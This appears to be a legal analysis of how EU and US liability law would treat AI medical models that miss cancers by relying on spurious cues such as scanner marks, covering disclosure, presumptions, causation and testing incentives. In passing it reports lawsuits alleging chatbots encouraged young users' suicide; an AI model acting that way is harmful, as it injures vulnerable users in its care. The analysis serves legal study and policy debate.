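If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, the court also considers any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A sepsis alarm that recognised patients only after their doctors had started treatment could also be criticised for failing to serve its purpose.

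A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a company that sells a general-purpose model could not rely on a notice against medical use if it could foresee that people would ask the model about their X-rays. But a competitor's better product does not by itself prove a defect, so a patient who showed only that another model finds more tumours would lose.

One missed tumour would not be enough to show a defect either, because no detector finds every tumour and the public cannot expect one to. Reliance on a scanner mark is a stronger ground, because patients can reasonably expect that a mark unrelated to their health will not determine whether a model finds their cancer.

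### A tumour missed because of a scanner mark

In a hypothetical case in Germany, a company trains a model to find lung tumours on chest X-rays and starts selling it in March 2027. Some of the training images carry a small mark from a scanner at a screening clinic, where most people were healthy, and the model learns to treat the mark as a sign of health. A hospital uses the same kind of scanner to X-ray a woman who has a tumour. The model detects nothing suspicious, and the radiologist trusts it. Doctors find the cancer nine months later, after it has spread.

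She must prove that she suffered damage, that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Her complaint is about the software that produced the "nothing suspicious" report, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage when it runs. She could give this reply if the developer objected that the report is only information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product.

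To obtain evidence from the developer, she first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. A second radiologist who can see the tumour on the original X-ray, the model's negative report and published research on scanner marks would probably be enough. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. In this case that could include:

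- where the training images came from, broken down by scanner and diagnosis;
- the model's accuracy on images from each scanner;
- any tests in which engineers added or removed marks;
- complaints from other hospitals;
- the log of her X-ray and the version of the model that read it.

The court can require the developer to present this in a form that she and her lawyers can understand, even if the developer has to compile new documents. To protect trade secrets, the court can restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearing.

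The recitals mention compiling and classifying existing evidence but not running new experiments, so a developer that never tested the effect of the mark would have no result to disclose. The model itself is arguably evidence in the developer's possession, but the directive does not settle whether a court could make the developer run it for the patient's expert. If so, the expert could erase the mark from the patient's X-ray and see whether the model's answer changed. The directive's disclosure rules do not extend to third parties, so if the patient had not sued the hospital, she might need national law to get its records.

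### When the court presumes a defect or a cause

| The court presumes | When | In the tumour case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | It withholds its accuracy figures for each scanner |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | It breaks a rule on testing medical devices |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Unlikely, since a missed tumour looks like an ordinary error |
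| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The court has found that the mark hides tumours, and a late diagnosis is the typical result |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that what she alleges is likely | Her expert has accuracy figures but cannot run the model |

The European Union names machine learning in the recitals as a kind of complexity that can justify the last presumption. The patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The directive sets no numerical threshold for this, but it is meant to be easier than proving the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

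Accuracy figures could help her to show it. Let s₀ be the share of tumours the model finds on images without the mark, and s₁ the share it finds on images with it. If the tumours in both groups are equally hard to see, then among the tumours missed on marked images, the share that the model would have found without the mark is at least

(s₀ − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₁)

Suppose the model finds 90 of every 100 tumours on images without the mark and 40 of every 100 on images with it. Of the 60 it misses on marked images, it would have found at least 50, or 83%, without the mark, so the mark probably explains why it missed hers. If the model found 85 of every 100 with the mark, the figure would be only 33%, and she would need evidence from her own X-ray.

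Erasing the mark and running the model again would provide that evidence, but it would also weaken her argument that proof is excessively difficult. She would then have to meet the ordinary standard of proof, though the result might be enough to meet it. The presumption would help her more if the developer had deleted the version that read her X-ray, or if nobody could separate the cue from the signs of disease.

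The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that the model also misses the patient's tumour when the mark is erased, or that the cancer was already incurable when the hospital took the X-ray. No presumption covers the damage, so she needs medical evidence that the delay left her worse off.

The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the claimant, although the developer might recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A licence clause that left all clinical judgment to the hospital would not limit her claim either. HeartWise's licence, which helped protect it in Alabama, would therefore be much less useful in a case like hers.

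A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. This helps people harmed by hidden shortcuts, because a patient may learn that the model missed her tumour long before she has reason to suspect that it relied on a shortcut. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

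### Whether anyone could have found the fault

A developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew. A developer would therefore not escape liability by showing that its engineers had never read about scanner marks or that its competitors did not test for them.

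The defence would almost certainly fail here. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that X-ray models can detect which hospital an image came from, and DeGrave and colleagues later showed how to swap a marker and measure the effect. By March 2027 such tests had been published for years. The developer could also have compared accuracy between scanners, even without suspecting any particular mark.

Under the directive, knowledge that becomes available after the sale also counts if the product is still within the manufacturer's control. Software remains within that control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If researchers published a new test in 2028 that exposed a shortcut, a developer still able to update the model could not safely rely on what was known in 2027.

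The defence is more likely to succeed if the cue works at every hospital, nobody has recorded it and people cannot see it in the image. Even then, the developer would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and a test that often misses a fault can still discover it. The best tool in *AuditBench* found planted flaws in 58% of runs. A developer that used such a tool carefully and missed a flaw might have a good answer to a negligence claim, but the tool's 58% success rate would weaken the argument that nobody could have found the flaw.

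### How careful testing still matters

The company would owe the patient the same compensation even if its engineers had run every reasonable check, because liability does not depend on carelessness. Article 11 makes no exception for checks that cost too much, so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it would have passed the American cost-benefit test.

Reasonableness still matters when the court decides how much safety the public may expect. Judges will probably consider what developers can achieve, and if several companies publish their accuracy for each scanner, it becomes easier to argue that patients may expect consistent results. Test records also give the developer evidence to rebut a presumption. The directive preserves claims under national negligence law, so a patient who can show carelessness may bring claims under both.

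The developer also has a financial reason to work out which checks are worthwhile, because it pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. That incentive is weaker if most patients never discover why the model failed.

### The AI Act's rules on data and robustness

A court deciding what safety the law requires will eventually have to consider the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 10, on data governance for high-risk systems, requires developers to document where their training data came from, examine it for biases likely to affect health and safety, and use data suited to the setting where customers will use the system. These requirements fit the scanner mark much better than the American rule on race, sex, age and similar traits does. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies.

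Neither article expressly requires developers to test whether changing an irrelevant feature changes the output. A regulator could still treat such a test as part of proving robustness, since a detector that misses tumours when a scanner adds a mark is not robust.

These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists both articles among the requirements that the European Commission proposed to postpone, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the postponement law in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices belong to the second group, and their original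 date was 2 August 2027.

For nearly 20 months, a patient can sue under the new liability rules but cannot base a presumption of defect on a breach of Article 10 or 15. She can still rely on the EU's existing rules for medical devices. After August 2028, a developer that never examined where its training images came from would probably face the presumption for breaking a mandatory safety rule.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the act's general duties into procedures that engineers can follow. Taylor Wessing reports that legislators set the later dates partly because these standards were not ready, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar reason. No harmonised standard therefore required tests of reliance on irrelevant features when the delay became law. If a future standard leaves such tests out, a developer that follows it could still be liable for a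 shortcut, because the directive excuses a defect only if compliance with legal requirements caused it, and harmonised standards are voluntary.

### Which countries have passed the law

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

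Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria still had only a ministry's draft. A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If her country misses the deadline, she may have to rely on older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

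The result could also depend on where she lives. Reed Smith reports that Finland does not allow the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption easier to obtain. The directive does not expressly permit that variation in wording, and a court may have to decide whether it is lawful.

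### Objections from both sides

German business groups worry most about disclosure. In a submission published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the chambers of commerce argued that companies could not be sure of protecting valuable secrets without closed court proceedings. They also objected to collective claims funded by third parties. The government had already written in its bill that the law must balance the interests involved and protect trade secrets effectively.

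The directive's safeguards answer part of the objection, because courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can restrict access to secret material. A patient's expert can learn that a model misses more tumours on images from one scanner without seeing the model's weights. The objection is stronger if the expert needs the model itself.

Companies also complain of uncertainty. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has called for official guidance on the presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Participants at the forum's March 2026 event warned that inconsistent national laws would increase the risk of lawsuits. The differences in Finland and Sweden support that concern. However, guidance could not remove all the uncertainty about what counts as "likely", because that depends on the evidence in each case.

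Politicians who want stronger protection for the public complain about what the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). It would have helped people suing for fault under national law, including those suing a hospital or other user of an AI system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, sometimes before a lawsuit began, and presumed a breach of the duty of care if the companies refused. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a proven fault had caused the system's output.

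For developers of high-risk systems, the faults that could have supported this last presumption in a negligence claim included breaches of the AI Act's requirements on data (Article 10) and on accuracy and robustness (Article 15). In the tumour case, the proposal would have helped the patient most against the hospital, for instance if staff had kept using the model after learning about the mark. She must now rely on national rules to obtain that evidence and prove causation.

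In October 2026, Socialist members of the European Parliament asked for the proposal back, and a Green member called for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents had exposed gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The 2024 directive does not fill the gap for businesses, because it compensates only natural persons. It also covers only products placed on the market or put into service, which may exclude a model still in testing.

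Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That answers the complaint about regulation better than the one about compensation, because regulators can fine a company under the act, but an injured patient cannot use it to claim damages.

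## Proposals for judging AI developers: harm rates, malfunction or strict liability

Under the new European rules, developers are liable for defective models regardless of how much care they took. In the United States, negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Legal scholars disagree about whether this should change and what courts should accept as proof of carelessness.

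An invented example shows how the proposals differ. Hospitals use a model to detect cancer in scans, and they act on its output without having a doctor read the scan too. Most hospitals label a scan when a doctor already suspects cancer, and the model has learned to rely on that label. One clinic does not use the label. For 1,000 patients with cancer, the table compares the number of cases the model missed with the number doctors would have missed.

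| Patients with cancer | Missed by doctors | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at the clinic | 10 | 40 |
| 900 elsewhere | 90 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

The clinic's doctors would have found at least 30 of the 40 cancers that the model missed there. One of the 40 patients sues the developer, which never compared the model's accuracy across hospitals.

### Comparing rates of harm

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) would judge the model by its results. He thinks comparing AI only with people sets too low a standard, because AI should outperform them at many tasks, and that there are often too few similar algorithms to provide a baseline. He would therefore combine the two groups, and an algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury at a higher rate than people and algorithms doing the same kind of work, taken together.

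Suppose doctors miss 10% of cancers and the model misses 6%. If each reads half of the scans, the combined miss rate is 8%. The model's rate is lower, so the developer is not negligent. The test gets harder to pass as better models arrive. If rival models that miss 2% of cancers read half of the scans, doctors read 40% and this model reads 10%, the combined rate falls to 5.6%, so the same model fails with its 6% rate.

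Diamantis argues that this rule would encourage companies to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. But the clinic's patients are less safe. If the court looked only at scans from the clinic and the work were split equally, the combined rate would be 25%, and the model would fail because its rate is 40%. The case therefore depends on whether the court treats reading scans without the label as a separate kind of work.

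The rule also leaves out how easily the developer could have prevented the harm. After comparing hospitals, a careful developer would have told the clinic not to use the model, which would have cut total missed cancers from 60 to 30. A developer that skipped the comparison would still pass at 6%.

### Malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, wants courts to keep using negligence. He rejects the argument that AI is too opaque for it. Courts judge carmakers by their policies, their decisions to release a car and its overall fatality rate, and they judge drivers without fully understanding how the human brain works. They can judge an AI developer's conduct in the same way. The patient's lawyers could ask whether anyone compared hospitals, what the developer knew and why it released the model. The developer could point to the model's low overall rate of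 missed cancers, but this would be only one piece of evidence.

Ramakrishnan also proposes a change to help people who cannot find out what a developer did wrong. A judge normally stops a claim before it reaches the jury if the claimant has no evidence of breach. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the accident itself can be enough evidence if it is the kind that usually results from carelessness. Ramakrishnan would apply similar reasoning when an AI model clearly malfunctions. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further proof of breach, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

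He suggests several definitions of a malfunction, including behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate legal wrong if a person did it, and behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. The doctrine would also help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access.

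A malfunction rule would help the cancer patient less, because one missed cancer does not suggest carelessness. A system that missed 40% of cancers at one clinic and 2% elsewhere might count as malfunctioning, but the patient would need those figures to show it, and they would already be good evidence for an ordinary negligence claim.

### Strict liability for frontier developers

Under strict liability, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the damage it causes even if he was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares these cases with frontier AI. The Third Restatement applies strict liability to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon, because it needs so much computing, but he expects a dispute over whether it is dangerous enough. In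 *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) also wants courts to have more freedom to award punitive damages, which punish the defendant as well as compensating the victim.

He objects to negligence because it deals with precautions. If a model develops a dangerous behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that admitted releasing a model despite a serious danger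 it could not control would risk punitive damages.

This reply is persuasive when a model is too dangerous to release. It is less helpful when a model does more good than harm and no one can find its remaining faults. The developer would then probably win a negligence case, and the injured patient would bear the loss.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for the harm its model does without receiving the full value of the good it does. At other hospitals in the example, the model finds at least 70 cancers that doctors would have missed, but the developer would get no credit for these in the clinic patient's lawsuit. The objection is weaker for a cancer detector than for general-purpose models, whose benefits are spread over many uses, because hospitals will pay more for a detector that finds more cancers.

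He also argues that strict liability gives weak incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. A company with less than $1 trillion in assets loses everything whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the company might win the case and survive if it took extra care.

Weil's proposal would probably not cover the cancer detector, because it is aimed at frontier AI and American courts normally limit this form of strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a legislature extended it to medical models, the patient would not have to prove fault, but she would still have to show that a doctor would have found her cancer.

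### Custom or reasonable care

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, asks whether courts should judge model builders by the customs of their profession or by ordinary reasonable care. He would reserve the professional standard for essential services that depend on individual judgement and carry a high risk of bad outcomes. Model builders use judgement mainly at the start, when they choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the data. Choi also did not think society yet depended on AI as it does on ordinary software. He therefore favoured strict liability for now. Later, courts could use professional custom where experts disagree about good practice and reasonable care where they agree.

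Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, is more favourable to custom, because practices are changing quickly and a custom-based standard leaves room for different approaches. Such a standard would also make experts explain in court what their industry ordinarily does. Reasonable care would require a developer to know commonly used techniques but not to apply cutting-edge research. He warns that strict liability loses much of its value if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at an acceptable cost. It then only discourages them from releasing models, which some critics would welcome.

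The choice of standard could decide the patient's case. Comparing accuracy between hospitals is simple, and researchers have published warnings about differences between hospitals since 2018, so a jury applying reasonable care could easily find a breach. Under professional custom, the developer could call an expert to testify that few companies make the comparison. Phuntsho and colleagues' review, which found that external validation was uncommon, would support this testimony. The patient would then have to persuade the court that the omission was obviously unacceptable, which Choi says can still lead to liability under a custom-based standard.

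### Errors that the user cannot foresee

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence can work well when people use AI to help them make decisions. Users often cannot tell an error from a success, because the AI may be finding patterns that people cannot see. Users also have limited attention and abilities, the software brings new security weaknesses, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. He fears that AI will reduce total injuries but leave the remaining victims without compensation, because the errors will be statistical certainties and no longer the user's fault.

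The clinic's patients fit this description. A doctor there could not know that the model needed a label, and the patients suffer two-thirds of its errors although they make up a tenth of the cases. But Selbst is writing about users. The developer had results from many hospitals and could have found the pattern. It would not need to have foreseen this particular label, since Choi explains that foreseeing the general nature of the harm is enough. Selbst proposes legislation requiring AI to be interpretable and transparent, which would still help the patient get the evidence she needs against the developer.

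### Judging outcomes or reasons

A court could find the fault in the example just by looking at outcomes for each hospital separately, without knowing why the model failed. Doctors missed 10% of cancers at the clinic, the same as elsewhere, which counters the objection that the clinic's cancers were harder to see. A failure this large shows up in a small number of cases. If the model missed cancers at the clinic at the same rate as at the other hospitals, the chance of it missing four or more of the clinic's first ten would be about 1 in 20,000.

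Outcome data are less useful when nobody has recorded which patients belong to the relevant groups. If every hospital used the label for some patients and not for others, their results could look alike even though unlabelled patients did badly at all of them. To find the problem, someone would have to suspect the label and test it directly. The right fix also depends on why the model failed. More training scans from the clinic might help if its scanner were unusual, but a model that relies on doctors' suspicions needs different training, or a warning against using it for patients nobody suspects.

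A developer should therefore have to report outcomes for each hospital and investigate the reasons when one group does much worse. This would cost far less than explaining every prediction.

### Proving that the missing test mattered

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that legal scholars writing about AI have largely avoided the question of causation. Like the family in the pneumonia example, a patient who blames a developer for not running a test has to prove what would have happened if the developer had run it.

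Suppose there is a 70% chance that the test would have revealed the problem and, if it had, an 80% chance that the developer would have told the clinic to use its doctors instead. The doctors would have found at least 30 of the 40 missed cancers, so her chance of a correct diagnosis would have been 75%. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only 42%. She therefore loses under the usual standard of proof, which requires more than 50%. Under strict liability she would need to prove only the last step, and she would win because its probability is 75%.

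Nobody can trace the causes inside an opaque model, so a claimant may be unable to connect the missing test with the harmful output. Ramakrishnan explains that Weil uses this problem as another argument for strict liability, and replies that American courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn customers, many courts presume that the customer would have followed a warning.

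He relies especially on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). The Second Circuit held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

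The *Zuchowicz* rule suits the clinic's patient well. Developers should compare hospitals because a model may fail at one of them, as this model did. The rule would not help a patient at another hospital whose cancer was among the 20 missed there, since the comparison would have shown nothing wrong. It also gives the judge a lot of discretion, so a patient with a strong case could not be sure of winning, and a developer might offer her less to settle. The European directive gives claimants more certainty by listing when a court must presume a causal link.

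### Why a developer might prefer not to know

In response to a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly before release. But test results can also show that a developer knew of a danger and that its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan compares this to lawsuits over toxic substances, where manufacturers have had reasons to avoid studying their own products.

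The incentive not to test is probably strongest after release. Suppose the cancer model has been in use for a year and has harmed 30 patients at the clinic, each with a claim worth $1 million. Without test results, a tenth of them would win, and the developer would pay $3 million. If tests revealed the fault, half would win, and the developer would pay $15 million. Testing would therefore add $12 million to the cost of past injuries. Fixing the fault would then save $3 million in claims each year, so a developer that cared only about money would take four years to recover the cost. If it didn't test, the model would harm another 30 patients every year.

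Before release, the model has not been used on any patients, so a developer can test and repair it without adding to its own liability. Testing at that stage increases the developer's legal risk mainly if the developer finds a fault and releases the model anyway.

Strict liability would only partly remove a developer's incentive to avoid testing its model. A claimant would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, and the developer's own tests could supply that proof. Evidence of what the developer knew could also still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could even strengthen the incentive, because a developer that avoided creating evidence about causation would no longer risk being found negligent for doing so.

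### Ways to encourage testing

**Mandatory testing** prevents developers from choosing not to learn about their models' risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate these risks, and must give independent people the power to check that they do it properly. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues for leaving new technology mostly to general legal principles, because early rules can lock in early designs and large companies can shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular attribution method or autoencoder. It is a weaker objection to requiring a medical developer to publish its model's accuracy at each test hospital, since any design can meet that rule and a small company can afford it.

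**Outside auditors** make it harder for a developer to choose only the tests its model will pass. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer injures someone without having hired competent, independent investigators to look regularly for that kind of risk. Legislatures could also add damages for failing to discover and disclose the harm. These penalties would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so they would do little about faults that patients never discover. Independence is also hard to secure. Former employees of the leading companies founded many of the organisations that test frontier models, and these organisations need the companies' permission to do their work.

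**Protection for good-faith testing** would reduce the legal risk of finding a fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is a partial model in American law. It generally bars a claimant from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, but courts often do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. A legislature could go further and bar punitive damages based on a test if the developer promptly reported the result and warned its customers. It should still allow the test as evidence, because the clinic's patients may have no other way to prove their case.

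**Insurance** could give insurers a financial reason to ask developers for tests. An insurer can charge more for an untested model, refuse to cover it or inspect the developer's work. But an insured developer also has less to lose from an accident, and some insurers have encouraged customers to hide information or treat safety as a box-ticking exercise. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that insurers are most likely to reduce harm from catastrophes that injure outsiders, and much less likely to reduce harm from small risks or product accidents. He proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the proposal, though his doubts about smaller risks go against that interest. A cancer detector that relies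 on a shortcut is closer to the small risks and product accidents, where he expects insurance to bring little benefit.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose different liability rules for different AI harms and argue that the insurance available should influence how much liability the law imposes. A rule that suits an AI-assisted cyberattack might therefore be wrong for a missed cancer diagnosis.

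### Duties in recent American legislation

Several recent laws touch on developers' care, but the ones Ramakrishnan lists are narrow:

| Law or bill | What it does | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require developers to adopt and publish safety protocols | Catastrophic harm from frontier models |
| California Senate Bill 243 | Lets injured people sue | Certain injuries from companion chatbots |
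| California Assembly Bill 316 | Stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy | Civil claims generally |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (a federal bill) | Would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission |

California's legislature wrote in the findings of Senate Bill 53 that safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care", but the bill does not make this a duty. None of the state laws in the table sets a general duty of care for building a model.

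Court rulings have not established the standard of care. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a chatbot, but a settlement was reported in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the developer's duty. If the cancer patient lived in California, Assembly Bill 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the model had picked up the shortcut on its own. She would still have to prove that a careful developer would have compared the hospitals.
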